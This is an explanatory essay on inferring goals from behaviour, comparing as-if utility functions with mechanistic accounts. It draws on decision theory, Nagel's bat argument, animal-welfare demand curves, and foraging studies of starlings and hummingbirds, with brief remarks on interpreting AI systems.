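# Inferring goals from behaviour: as-if utility functions and mechanistic accounts in animals and AI systems

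## Utility functions, decision rules and what it means to behave "as if"

An as-if utility function is a numerical ranking of outcomes that an observer attributes to an animal, a person or a machine based on its choices. Biologists attribute one when they write that a foraging bird maximises its energy intake, and economists do so when they write that a firm maximises profit. AI researchers do the same when they fit a scale of values to a language model's answers. A mechanistic account instead identifies the parts of the system, such as neurons or the numerical weights of a network, and shows how they produce the behaviour.

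An as-if utility function and a mechanistic account of the same system may agree, but they need not, because very different mechanisms can produce the same choices. Researchers now have both descriptions for some animals and artificial systems and can compare them. The vocabulary for this comparison comes mostly from decision theory, a field shared by philosophy and economics. Decision theory developed around human choices, so its terms need some adapting to describe a worm or a neural network.

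### Preference and utility

Decision theory starts from preferences between pairs of options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes preferring an option as judging it more desirable or choice-worthy than another, and most philosophers take that judgement to explain the choice. Many economists instead use the notion of revealed preference, which they define by choice alone, so someone who takes an apple when a pear is also on offer prefers the apple. This definition assumes nothing about a mind, so it applies to a starling as easily as to a shopper. Decision theorists usually require preferences to be complete, meaning that the chooser can rank any two options. If preference is just choice, every chooser meets this requirement, because it always ends up taking something.

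A utility function assigns a number to each option so that preferred options get higher numbers. For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive. Transitivity means that a chooser who ranks C at least as high as B, and B at least as high as A, also ranks C at least as high as A. The numbers at this stage are ordinal, meaning that only their order matters, so utilities of 1, 2 and 3 describe the same chooser as 1, 2 and 300.

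Order alone is not enough once outcomes become uncertain, because then it matters how much better one outcome is than another. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, proposed to measure this with lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the method with three holidays. Someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and of Cardiff at 1. Now offer this person either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the chance of Cardiff until they no longer mind which they get. Suppose that happens at a chance of 3/4. The expected utility of the lottery is the sum of the utilities of its prizes, each multiplied by its probability:

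3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75

Bangkok therefore has a utility of 0.75.

That number can be used to predict choices the person has not yet made. Suppose one gamble gives a 50% chance of Bangkok, another gives a 40% chance of Cardiff, and both otherwise give Amsterdam. Their expected utilities are 0.375 and 0.4, so an expected-utility maximiser takes the gamble on Cardiff. If the person takes the gamble on Bangkok, the description is wrong. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as with temperature. Utilities of 1, 4 and 5 for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff give expected utilities of 2.5 and 2.6, and so the same choice. Because the scale is arbitrary, utilities cannot be compared across choosers, and two people with identical utilities might differ enormously in how much they care where they go.

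### What the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem proves

The holiday example assumed that the person weighs lotteries by their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern replaced that assumption with four conditions on preferences between lotteries. The first two are completeness and transitivity. The third, continuity, requires that if B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is as good as B. The fourth, independence, requires that mixing two options with the same chance of some other outcome leaves the preference between them unchanged. They proved that preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries as the chooser does. This function is unique apart from its zero and unit. An observer can therefore describe a chooser as maximising expected utility if and only if the chooser's preferences are consistent in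 this sense.

Real people often fail the test. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known case in the early 1950s. In one version, 100 numbered tickets go into a draw. The first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. The second choice is between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33, with nothing on the rest. Many people take the certain money in the first choice and the $2,500 gamble in the second. Writing u for utility, the first choice requires

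0.34 u($2,400) > 0.33 u($2,500) + 0.01 u($0)

and the second requires the reverse inequality. No assignment of numbers satisfies both.

An as-if claim can therefore be false, but whether a choice contradicts it depends on how the observer describes the outcomes. If "nothing, when I could have had $2,400 for certain" counts as a different outcome from "nothing", the contradiction in Allais's case disappears. Taken further, redescribing outcomes can make any behaviour fit. If the observer assigns a utility of 1 to whatever the system does and 0 to everything else, even a stone lying in a field maximises utility. For an as-if claim to be informative, the observer has to settle what counts as an outcome before looking at the choices.

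The theorem also doesn't specify how a chooser arrives at its choices. Two machines could face the same finite set of holiday lotteries and always choose alike. One stores the numbers 0, 0.75 and 1, multiplies them by the probabilities, adds the results and picks the lottery with the highest total. The other stores a long ranked list of lotteries and picks whichever option is higher on the list. The machines have different decision rules, meaning the procedures that turn options, information and goals into a choice. Only the first contains anything that looks like a utility, but an observer could not tell from their choices which machine was which.

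Defenders of expected utility theory sometimes argue that if an agent can be represented as having utilities and degrees of belief, it really has them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* calls this premise the Reality Condition and reports objections from Jean Hampton, Lyle Zynda, and Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg. They argue that the same preferences also fit an agent whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability and who does not maximise expected utility. Any reason to favour one representation over the other must therefore come from something besides the preferences, and whether there is such a reason is part of a longer dispute over whether utilities are real.

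Beliefs raise a related difficulty, because choosers usually have to judge the probabilities for themselves. The statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that preferences meeting a longer list of axioms determine a probability function as well as a utility function. His proof relies on staking the same prize on two different events and seeing which bet the chooser prefers. This works only if the prize is worth the same whichever event occurs, which may not be true in the field. A bird that searches the left-hand patch may expect more food there, or it may prefer the food there. A single choice can't distinguish these explanations because it reflects both belief and desire. Philosophers call this problem underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits several incompatible hypotheses equally well.

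### Friedman's billiard player

Hardly anyone believes that people calculate expected utilities before they act. In 1948 the economist Milton Friedman, writing with Savage, replied that expected utility theory requires only that people behave as if they did. Friedman extended this defence to economics in general in 1953, and its most famous illustration is an expert billiard player. One could predict the player's shots very well by supposing that the player knows the formulas for the best line of travel, judges every angle exactly and solves the equations instantly. Nobody thinks the player does this, but Friedman argued that the supposition works because someone who could not reach much the same result by some means would not be an expert.

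Friedman judged a theory by the accuracy of its predictions and did not treat the realism of its assumptions as a separate test. His argument relies on years of practice and competition to remove the billiard players whose shots do not resemble the solutions to the equations. Evolution and training exert their own kinds of selection on animals and neural networks, which is a fair reason to expect as-if descriptions to work for them too. It is a much weaker reason outside the conditions in which the selection took place. On a table with a warped cushion, for example, the equations would still give the best shot, but the expert might well miss it.

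Friedman accepted that a hypothesis needs a statement of where it holds. The formula for a body falling in a vacuum, for example, predicts the fall of a compact ball dropped from a roof well and that of a feather badly. He also suggested that the leaves of a tree are positioned as if each one sought to maximise the sunlight it receives, a rule that correctly implies denser foliage on the south side. Yet he preferred the explanation that sunlight helps leaves grow, because it belongs to a more general theory that has more ways of being wrong and has survived more tests. He denied that realism had anything to do with this preference, but a description of the process still did better than the as-if rule by his own standard of prediction. The behavioural economists Colin Camerer and George Loewenstein later rejected that standard, holding that the final test of a theory is whether it correctly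 identifies the causes of behaviour.

### What a mechanistic account contains

*Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they are "productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a final one. Its standard example is the passage of a signal between nerve cells. The first cell releases neurotransmitter molecules, which diffuse across the gap, bind to receptors on the second cell and change its voltage. If nobody can say what activity leads from one stage to the next, the explanation is incomplete. Later definitions drop the regularity requirement to include mechanisms that work once or unreliably, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) identifies four elements in all the leading versions: a phenomenon to explain, parts, causal relations among the parts, and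 their organisation.

A thermostat can be described by an as-if goal or by its mechanism. It behaves as though it preferred the room to be at 70 degrees. In an old-fashioned model, a strip made of two metals bends as it cools and closes a switch that starts the furnace. Both descriptions predict what happens on an ordinary winter evening. But if someone holds an ice cube against the strip in a warm room, the furnace starts, which the mechanism predicts but which contradicts the goal of keeping the room at 70 degrees. Deliberate changes like this are called interventions, and they can help correct an as-if description as well as refute it. In this case, the corrected description is that the thermostat behaves as though it cared about the temperature of the strip.

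As-if accounts are still useful alongside mechanistic ones, partly because nobody knows the mechanism for many systems. They can also apply more widely. The billiard formulas cover every expert, whatever goes on in each player's head, while an account of one player's nerves and muscles might not apply to the next.

### Kacelnik's three meanings of "rational"

Much confusion about animal choice comes from the word "rational", which, as the behavioural ecologist Alex Kacelnik pointed out in 2006, means different things in different disciplines. Philosophers and psychologists call a belief or action rational if the creature reached it by reasoning. Economists call choices rational if they are consistent, whatever the goal and however the choices came about. Biologists call behaviour rational if it maximises inclusive fitness (the success of an animal's genes, including the copies its relatives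 carry) in the circumstances in which the species evolved.

Consistent choice, biological fitness and reasoning do not guarantee one another. An animal that always took the smaller of two meals could satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory and still starve. An animal with state-dependent preferences, which change with a condition such as hunger, may feed itself well but look inconsistent to someone who records its choices over a day and ignores when it last ate. Berg and Gigerenzer (2006), in *Peacemaking among Inconsistent Rationalities?*, credit Kacelnik, Cynthia Schuck-Paim and Lorena Pompilio with showing that the economists' axioms are neither necessary nor sufficient for biologically adaptive behaviour. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem concerns only consistency, so inferring fitness or reasoning requires further evidence.

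### Process, content and experience

The complaint that "we cannot know what is going on inside it" is ambiguous. The observer may not know how the system works, what it believes and wants, or what it experiences, and may learn one of these without learning the others.

The process is the sequence of physical or computational steps from input to choice. Researchers know only parts of it for most animals. For an artificial neural network, anyone with the files can read every weight and record every intermediate value, but the weights are numbers without labels. Chalmers (2025) observes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that we can know nearly all of the algorithm an AI system runs, but that researchers still have no broad and reliable technique for using this knowledge to determine what the system believes or aims at.

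Those labels would supply content, but finding that a network represents a war is not enough, since a system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has a war as its goal. Chalmers compares the problem to an older one about people. In the 1970s Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could work out a stranger's beliefs, desires and meanings from behaviour alone. David Lewis gave his interpreter every physical fact about the stranger, including facts about the brain, and still had to ask how to work out the beliefs, desires and meanings from them. Proposed solutions usually look at what an internal state carries information about, or at what it makes the system do. Chalmers thinks that the first approach works better for perception than for abstract ideas, and that the second often leaves several possible answers.

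Theorists also disagree about what a belief is. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contrasts representationalist theories, which locate a belief in an internal representation, with dispositionalist theories, which define it by its match with behaviour. On a dispositionalist theory, watching a system for long enough, in varied enough conditions, might settle what it believes, but a representationalist would still want to examine its internal representations.

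A system's experience is what it is like, if anything, to be that system. Thomas Nagel's essay on bats made this the standard example of something an outside observer cannot access. A complete log of a system's beliefs and goals would not contain it, so Chalmers treats logging conscious states as a separate task from logging thoughts.

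## The bat: what Nagel's argument puts beyond an observer

Thomas Nagel's paper *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974) is about the mind-body problem, the question of how mental states relate to physical ones. Nagel argued that the physical theories of mind of the time had left out consciousness. He chose bats as his example because they are mammals, so few people doubt that they have experiences, yet they perceive the world mainly through a sense that humans lack.

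### The argument step by step

Nagel starts from the definition that an organism has conscious mental states if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism. He calls this the subjective character of experience. "What it is like" means how things are for the bat itself, not what they resemble in human life.

He then argued that the leading analyses of the mind fail to capture subjective character. Many philosophers of the time defined a mental state by its functional role, meaning what causes it and what it causes. On this view, hunger is roughly the state that a lack of food produces and that leads to eating. Nagel objected that one could ascribe functional states, and intentional states such as beliefs and desires, to "robots or automata that behaved like people though they experienced nothing". He accepted that experiences cause behaviour and have functional roles, and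 denied only that the role is all there is to them. In a footnote he allowed that such robots might be impossible, because anything complex enough to behave like a person might have experiences. He added that, if so, nobody could discover this just by analysing the concept of experience.

Next, Nagel ties subjective character to a point of view. In his sense, a point of view is a type that many individuals can share, so his point is not that each person's experience is private. One person can correctly say what another's experience is like if they are similar enough for the first to take up the second's point of view. This becomes harder the less alike they are. Even among humans, a person who can see and hear has trouble understanding what experience is like for someone born deaf and blind.

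The problem is much worse with a bat. Most bats emit rapid, high-pitched shrieks, and their brains compare these with the echoes to work out the distance, size, shape, motion and texture of nearby objects. Nagel argues that if he imagined having webbed arms and poor eyesight, catching insects in his mouth and spending the day upside down in an attic, he would learn only what it would be like for him to behave as a bat does, not what it is like for the bat. Imagining additions to his present experience or subtractions from it does not help, because he would still be drawing on human experience. Even if he could gradually turn into a bat, nothing in his present constitution would let him imagine what the later stages would be like. He can form only a schematic idea of a bat's experience, in which bats feel some version of pain, fear, hunger and lust.

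Humans' inability to imagine a bat's experience does not show that there is nothing more specific to know about it. Intelligent Martians might be just as unable to imagine human experience, and if they concluded that humans had only a few general types of mental state, humans would know they were wrong.

The last step concerns objective description, by which Nagel means description that creatures with very different senses could all understand. A Martian without eyes could understand lightning as a physical event, because the physicist doesn't have to explain how lightning looks to people. Science usually progresses by relying less on how things appear to a particular species. But to explain experience is to explain how things appear to the subject, so a description that drops the subject's point of view leaves out what it was meant to explain.

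Nagel concluded that nobody yet understands how physicalism, the view that mental states are states of the body, could be true. He did not conclude that it is false. He compared the situation to that of a person who knows nothing of metamorphosis, locks a caterpillar in a sterile safe and finds a butterfly there weeks later. That person would have good reason to believe that the butterfly had been the caterpillar, but would have no idea how the change could have happened.

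### Ascribing a goal without ascribing a feeling

A biologist can ascribe goals or utilities to a bat without contradicting Nagel's argument. Suppose the biologist records which insects a bat chases and finds that its choices fit a utility function that ranks large moths above small ones. An automaton that felt nothing could make the same choices, and the same function would describe it equally well. The ascription can therefore be true, and predict the next chase correctly, without settling whether the bat enjoys the moth. The utilities also would not measure how strong any enjoyment was, since they cannot be compared between bats.

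Examining the bat's brain would not remove the difficulty. In an essay added to the fiftieth-anniversary edition, *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (2024), Nagel writes that an organism could, without contradiction, fit any behavioural, functional, physiological or chemical description and not be conscious. A mechanistic account might correct the biologist's utility function, perhaps by showing that the bat responds to an echo's loudness rather than the moth's size, but by Nagel's reasoning it would not entail that the bat felt anything.

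But evidence can support a conclusion without entailing it. Nagel assumes that bats have experiences, and he thinks an animal's structure and behaviour justify ascribing general types of experience to it. In the 2024 essay he also suggests a deeper connection between feeling and action. Dehydration causes thirst and thirst causes drinking, but only through internal detectors, nerves and muscles. Nagel suspects that a central state with both a physical and a mental aspect lies between these causes and effects, and that thirst is how this state feels from the inside. The feeling and the tendency to drink would then be necessarily connected, even though our present concepts make them look separable.

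Nagel calls this pure speculation. He adds that if physical concepts alone explained drinking equally well, we would have too little reason to prefer his theory to one that treats the feeling as a side effect. He recommends looking first at pleasure, pain, hunger and thirst, where the link with behaviour is most direct. Observers are also most likely to have these states in mind when they say what an animal wants.

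### Objective phenomenology and the dispute with Ristau

The 1974 paper ends by proposing an "objective phenomenology", a project to develop new concepts for describing experiences, at least in part, to beings incapable of having them. Nagel observed that people can currently think about the character of an experience only by imagining having it. One might begin by trying to explain sight to a person blind from birth. Comparisons such as "red is like the sound of a trumpet" would be little use, but Nagel expected the structure of perception to be easier to convey. A blind person can learn, for instance, that near objects hide the ones behind them and that orange looks closer to red than green does.

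Research on bats has produced descriptions of this sort. The neuroscientist James Simmons reports that bats perceive their surroundings through representations that remain auditory. Their brains do not seem to convert calls and echoes entirely into a visual spatial display, and the timing of neural responses directly affects what they perceive. Someone who thinks of sonar as a dim form of eyesight can use these findings to correct that idea, even without being able to imagine what perceiving by timing is like.

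In 1973 and 1974, Nagel had long conversations about animal consciousness with Donald Griffin, the zoologist who co-discovered bat sonar and later campaigned for the scientific study of animal consciousness. Ristau (2024), in *Précis of "Birds, Bats and Minds"*, summarises her biography of Griffin and his case for animal consciousness. Griffin proposed to look for evidence in the brain activity that accompanies consciousness, in animals' versatility in meeting new challenges, and in their communication. Ristau includes Nagel's assertions about "inaccessible" science among the inhibiting assumptions that Griffin considered.

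In a published reply, Nagel objected that Ristau "seriously misrepresents" him by saying he thinks a bat's experience is wholly unknowable. He welcomed the findings she described, saying they were precisely the kind he had envisioned for an objective phenomenology. The original paper largely supports him. In a footnote, he writes that his point is "not that we cannot know what it is like to be a bat", and suggests that blind people who detect objects by clicking their tongues might be able to imagine a bat's sonar roughly. Yet in the same paper he describes the specific character of a bat's experience as beyond our ability to conceive, and in his 2024 preface he calls it something people "didn't and couldn't know". He seems to think that research can reveal much of the structure of a bat's experience but not its full character.

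Experiments can show which differences a bat's sonar detects and how its brain encodes them, but these findings describe the structure of the bat's experience only if we assume the bat experiences its sonar at all.

### Akins and Dennett on whether bats have a point of view

Akins (1993), in *What is it Like to Be Boring and Myopic?*, questioned that assumption using the neuroscience of echolocation. She imagined an operator inside the bat's brain, the "wingflapper", who flies the animal by reading dials that show properties of a target such as its range and direction. The dials stand for regions of the auditory cortex that extract these quantities from the echoes. A fairly simple control system could replace the operator by connecting the readings to the wings, with a rule such as turning sharply upwards when something large looms ahead. The bat would then not need to combine the readings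 into a representation of a moth or a tree. Akins suggested that a creature may have no point of view if it represents no objects.

Dennett (1993), in *Back from the Drawing Board*, compared the wingflapper to the workers at the Oak Ridge uranium plant during the Second World War, who made the right adjustments to the process at the right time without knowing that they were enriching anything. The comparison also shows how as-if descriptions can mislead, since an observer may say that the bat wants to catch the moth when nothing in the bat's sonar system stands for a moth. Dennett recommends predicting what animals will do by ascribing beliefs and desires to them, which he calls the intentional stance, but he acknowledged that this could impose human concepts on a bat.

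In *Strong Neurophilosophy and the Matter of Bat Consciousness*, the philosopher Sean Allen-Hermanson checked Akins's account against the evidence. Akins had pointed out that many neurons in the bat's auditory cortex respond only to narrow features of an echo, but Allen-Hermanson notes that the same is true of many neurons in human sensory areas. She had also argued that bats drop information at each stage of a hunt. But a bat that narrowly misses a moth continues the final phase or returns to the approach phase, as though it remembered what it was chasing, whereas a rigid routine would require it to go back to searching. In another experiment, bats changed their flight and calls when researchers put an obstacle in their flight corridor, and the reaction faded with time, presumably once they had updated a spatial map.

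Allen-Hermanson also cites studies of vision in the little brown bat, the species at the centre of Akins's argument. The bats could see moving stripes equivalent to objects about 4 millimetres wide, and when partly deafened, they used vision in dim light to avoid strings 2 millimetres thick. So even if echolocation were unconscious, bats might still have a point of view. The evidence that they are inflexible automatons looks weak, and Akins herself presented her conclusion as tentative and mentioned some of the contrary evidence, including the bats' ability to find their own young in a crowded roost.

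Disproving the automaton story does not prove that bats feel anything, though. Akins's argument needs a further premise linking consciousness to representations that are widely available for planning and action. Allen-Hermanson finds theories that make this link plausible, and if they are right, the bat is probably conscious. Nagel would reply that a robot could have all those representations and experience nothing. Akins set aside the question of whether such representations are enough for experience, so neither her evidence nor the evidence against her resolves it.

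Dennett thought that studying what a bat's brain represents, and how, would answer more and more questions about what it is like to be a bat. He tried to shift the burden of proof by challenging Nagel to name any interesting subjective fact that such research would never establish. The challenge is effective against anyone who calls bats a mystery before looking at the research. But Nagel could not meet it on Dennett's terms, because a description available to every observer leaves out the facts he has in mind. New findings about bats could not settle the disagreement, because Dennett takes the failure to state such a fact as a reason to doubt that there is one, while Nagel thinks we should expect the failure if he is right.

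Dennett also doubted that any one of the many parallel processes in a bat's brain should count as the bat's own perspective. In people, he argued, the story that counts is roughly the one a person would tell if asked, and bats can't tell stories. This is a high standard, since young children can't tell them either. In Birch's (2025) dialogue *Why is animal consciousness controversial?*, the moderate character, Moderus, argues that speech was never our only evidence of other minds. Moderus thinks feeling is by far the best explanation of why a small child laughs and cries, and that the same reasoning applies to a dog chasing a ball.

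### Dawkins's demand curves

The zoologist Marian Dawkins wanted evidence about animals' feelings that people could use on farms and in zoos and laboratories. In *From an animal's point of view*, Dawkins (1990) proposed measuring how much an animal will do or give up to reach or escape a situation, and treating that as an index of how the animal "feels" (her quotation marks) about it. Usually the animal has to work, for example by pecking a key or pressing a lever.

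Her main tool was the price elasticity of demand, which economists define as the percentage change in the amount consumed divided by the percentage change in price. Imagine a hen that pays 10 pecks for each portion of food and 10 pecks for each visit to a box of litter, where it can scratch and dustbathe. It takes 100 portions and makes 20 visits a day. Both prices then rise by 10%, to 11 pecks. The hen now takes 99 portions, a fall of 1%, and makes 16 visits, a fall of 20%. The elasticities are

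food: −1% / 10% = −0.1

litter: −20% / 10% = −2

Demand is inelastic when this number lies between 0 and −1, and elastic when it is below −1. The hen's total work for food has risen from 1,000 pecks to 1,089, while its work for litter has fallen from 200 to 176. Dawkins argued that animals are very likely to suffer without the things for which they show inelastic demand, and that designers of animal housing should provide those things first.

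Elasticity often changes with the work required per item. An animal may keep up its consumption while little work is required and give up when the requirement becomes very high. One common equation sets elasticity to b − aP, where P is the work required per item and a and b are numbers fitted to the animal's behaviour. Total work peaks where elasticity reaches −1, at P = (1 + b)/a. If b is −0.1 and a is 0.01, this happens at 90 pecks per item. A hen would therefore appear to treat the item as a necessity if tested only between 10 and 20 pecks, but not if tested only above 90.

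Elasticity can also mislead as a measure of how strongly an animal wants something. Kirkden, Edwards and Broom (2003), in *A theoretical comparison of the consumer surplus and the elasticities of demand*, point out that it ignores how much work the animal must do to maintain its consumption. A hen might keep making 20 visits a day to litter when the pecks required per visit rise from 10 to 11, and 20 visits a day to a nest when they rise from 200 to 220. The elasticity is zero in both cases, but the hen makes twenty times as many pecks for the nest.

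In *Using economic techniques to assess what animals value*, Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough describe several alternative measures, which they used in a four-year study of mink. The reservation price is the most work an animal will do for one visit to a resource. Consumer surplus, an area under the demand curve, is the difference between the most work the animal would have done for all its visits and the work it did. If a hen would give up to 50 pecks for its first visit to the litter, 30 for its second and 10 for its third, its reservation price is 50. If each visit takes 10 pecks, the hen makes three visits for 30 pecks when it would have given up to 90, so the surplus is 60. Income elasticity measures how consumption changes when the animal's income falls, for example when it has less time to work.

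These measures can rank what an animal wants under given conditions, but they don't measure what it feels. A thermostat set to 70 degrees runs its furnace until the room reaches that temperature, whatever the price of fuel. Its demand for heat is perfectly inelastic, but hardly anyone thinks it suffers in a cold room. Dawkins's inference depends on the biological premise that suffering evolved as a mechanism for avoiding danger and threats to fitness. Mason and colleagues state a similar premise as a condition, arguing that if feelings motivate behaviour in other animals as they do in humans, measuring those animals' preferences will reveal what gives them pleasure.

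Birch's sceptical character, Skepticus, uses blindsight to challenge this kind of premise. Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex report seeing nothing in part or all of their visual field, yet what is there can still guide their actions. One such patient walked down a long corridor, avoiding the obstacles. Information can evidently guide skilled behaviour without any experience the person can report. This weakens the inference from a bat's agile flight to conscious experience of sonar, but it is less damaging to Dawkins's proposal, which concerns how hard an animal will work for something, not how well it steers.

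Moderus replies that there is little reason to think unfelt emotions generally motivate people, and says he returned to a museum the following year because he had enjoyed it. Skepticus holds that such first-person evidence has no place in science. Without it, demand curves would still show what an animal will work for, but they would give no grounds for saying it feels anything. In *Through animal eyes*, Dawkins later called sentience "the hard problem" and warned against claiming too much for the evidence, including evidence from asking animals what they want.

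## Starlings and hummingbirds: working out what a bird maximises

Dawkins's demand curves show how hard an animal will work for one resource at a time. Behavioural ecologists, who study behaviour as a product of natural selection, usually look for a single quantity that would explain an animal's choices among many options. In foraging research, they call this quantity the currency. It serves as a utility function, but Bateson (2010) points out in *Rational Choice Behavior* that a biologist can measure joules and seconds first and then check whether the choices follow them, whereas economists cannot measure utility apart from what people choose.

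Fitness is a poor measure of what a bird maximises during a single meal. To measure how one kind of flower affects a hummingbird's fitness, a biologist would have to compare the lifetime reproduction of birds that fed on it with that of birds that fed elsewhere. The hummingbird doesn't have this information while it feeds either. Bateson says that biologists therefore look for a quantity that the animal can track over minutes and that correlates with its lifetime fitness. The usual candidate is net energy gained per unit of time, but for a small bird on a winter evening, the chance of surviving the night may be a better one.

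### Walking or flying for food

Bautista, Tinbergen and Kacelnik (2001), in *To walk or to fly?*, gave starlings two ways of earning food. Flying brought food faster than walking but used much more energy. The experimenters set the amount of flying needed for one reward at eleven values, and for each value they adjusted the amount of walking needed until the birds were indifferent between the two. This is the same method as adjusting a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam until it is as good as Bangkok.

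They compared these indifference points with the predictions of three currencies. Gross rate is the energy gained per second. Net rate subtracts the energy the bird uses in that second. Efficiency is the energy gained divided by the energy used. To derive the predictions, let a reward contain g joules. Getting it takes F seconds by flying, during which the bird uses f watts on average, or W seconds by walking, at w watts. A bird is indifferent when its currency has the same value for both modes:

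gross rate: g/W = g/F, so W = F

net rate: g/W − w = g/F − f, so W = g / (g/F − f + w)

efficiency: g/(wW) = g/(fF), so W = F × f/w

Suppose, for illustration, that a reward contains 400 joules and that the bird uses 2 watts when foraging on foot and 12 when foraging by air. The second figure is an average over the whole cycle, including time on the ground. In an earlier starling experiment, Bautista and colleagues (1998), in *Optimal Foraging and Beyond*, put the cost of flight itself at between 45.5 and 52.3 watts. A bird that spent a fifth of the cycle in the air at 50 watts and the rest at 2.5 watts would average 12. The currencies then predict that the bird will be indifferent at these walking times:

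| Flying time per reward | Gross rate | Net rate | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 13 seconds | 60 seconds |
| 20 seconds | 20 seconds | 40 seconds | 120 seconds |
| 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 120 seconds | 180 seconds |

A bird that maximised gross rate would ignore effort and walk only if walking were at least as quick. One that maximised efficiency would accept a very long walk to save energy. The predictions for gross rate and efficiency are straight lines, while the net-rate prediction starts close to the gross-rate line and curves upwards. Testing eleven values therefore helped, because with only one, an error in the estimated energy use could have made the wrong currency look right.

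Net rate fitted the starlings' choices best, in both the shape of the curve and the actual values, but it did not explain how much the birds foraged. In the example, a bird that flies 20 seconds for each reward makes a net gain of 8 watts, while a resting bird loses 1 watt, so a bird that maximised net rate over the day would hardly ever rest while food was available. The starlings foraged for only a fraction of the time they had. In the 1998 experiment, in which the birds earned all their food in the apparatus, net rate also accounted for how they divided their foraging between walking and flying, but it no longer fitted when resting time was included.

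Bautista, Tinbergen and Kacelnik suggested that predators might make foraging more dangerous than resting, while walking and flying might be about equally dangerous. If the danger is as bad for the bird as losing k watts, both modes are worth 8 − k. The bird is still indifferent between them, but prefers to rest once k exceeds 9. This would explain both results, although nobody had measured k. They also suggested that the birds' decision mechanism might respond oddly to a laboratory in which each item of food takes a fixed amount of work, since effort in the wild is less predictable. The experiment therefore supports the fairly narrow claim that a foraging starling chooses between walking and flying as if it maximised net rate.

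Even that much is hard to establish without a well-designed choice. *What Currency Do Bumble Bees Maximize?* reanalyses measurements of bumblebees moving between flowers on a monkshood plant. The original researcher, Graham Pyke, had compared several rules of movement and predicted that bees would use the one with the highest net rate. But the estimated rate of energy use was 0.010 under every rule, so a rule with a higher gross rate also had a higher net rate and a higher efficiency. Always choosing the closest flower scored lowest on all three currencies and the bees' actual sequences tied for highest, so the bees could have been maximising any of them.

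Kacelnik later also cautioned that he and his colleagues had partly picked the currency by looking at the starlings' choices, so the good fit does not show on its own that starlings have a consistent utility function. Had efficiency fitted best, they would have concluded that starlings maximise efficiency. The circularity is limited, because the team derived eleven numerical predictions from each currency, using times and energy use, and all three currencies could have failed. Net rate also had some support from another kind of choice, as Kacelnik had found in 1984 that a version of it best predicted how much food parent starlings collected before flying back to their nestlings.

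### A third flower changes the ranking

Wild rufous hummingbirds had less consistent preferences. Hurly and Oseen (1999), in *Context-dependent, risk-sensitive foraging preferences in wild rufous hummingbirds*, offered them artificial flowers that held 30 microlitres of sugar solution on average. The amount was always the same in constant flowers, varied somewhat in medium-variance flowers, and varied a lot in high-variance flowers. Given two types, the birds preferred the constant flower to either of the others. According to Kacelnik's account, they also preferred medium variance to high variance. But given all three, they preferred the medium-variance flower to the constant one, and the constant one to the high-variance one.

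A utility function can describe the choices between pairs. Suppose the utility of a drink is the square root of its volume. A constant 30 microlitres then has a utility of 5.48. The medium-variance flower, which holds either 15 or 45 with equal chances, has an expected utility of 5.29, and one that holds either nothing or 60 has an expected utility of 3.87. The curve flattens as volume rises, so losing 15 microlitres lowers utility more than gaining 15 raises it, and the bird avoids variance. But a flower's utility does not change when a third flower appears, so no such function can also describe the choices among all three, where the bird prefers the medium-variance flower to the constant one.

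The birds broke a principle that economists call independence from irrelevant alternatives, which holds that the preference between two options should not depend on whether an inferior third option is present. Bateson and colleagues (2002) noted that the few tests of whether animals choose consistently had all found violations, in honeybees and grey jays as well as hummingbirds.

### Inconsistency, information or hunger

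One explanation is that hummingbirds really are inconsistent, because they judge flowers by comparison and have no fixed value for each. In Bateson's account of a later experiment, birds chose between a sweet flower (20 microlitres of 40% sucrose) and a large one (40 microlitres of 20%). Researchers then added one of two decoys, each worse than one of the flowers already on offer. A decoy with 10 microlitres of 30% sucrose made the sweet flower more popular, and one with 30 microlitres of 10% made the large flower more popular relative to the sweet one.

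A simple rule could produce these shifts without the bird needing to know how much energy any flower contains. Suppose the bird ranks the flowers by sweetness and by volume, then takes the one with the lowest combined rank. When only the sweet and large flowers are present, each comes first on one measure and second on the other, so they tie at 3. The decoy of 10 microlitres of 30% is sweeter than the large flower but smaller than the sweet one, so the large flower drops to third for sweetness. The sweet flower still totals 3, but the large one now totals 4. With the other decoy, the sweet flower drops to third for volume and the bird chooses the large one.

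Alternatively, the set of flowers might give the bird information about the future. In 2014 the biologists John McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Alasdair Houston showed mathematically that an animal that maximises its rate of food gain can violate both transitivity and independence from irrelevant alternatives. This can happen if options come and go, and those available now indicate which will be available soon. A highly variable flower might be a sign that food is about to become unreliable, which would make a chance of a large drink now worth more than usual to a hummingbird. Nobody knows whether Hurly and Oseen's birds made this kind of inference. Experimenters could test the idea by training some birds where the third flower predicts later food and others where it does not.

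The birds' preferences might also depend on their state, and their hunger might have changed between the tests. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, argued that experiments on animals often change the subjects' state by accident. An experimenter can tell people what the options are, but an animal has to learn by trying them, and it may end up hungrier if one of the options is poor.

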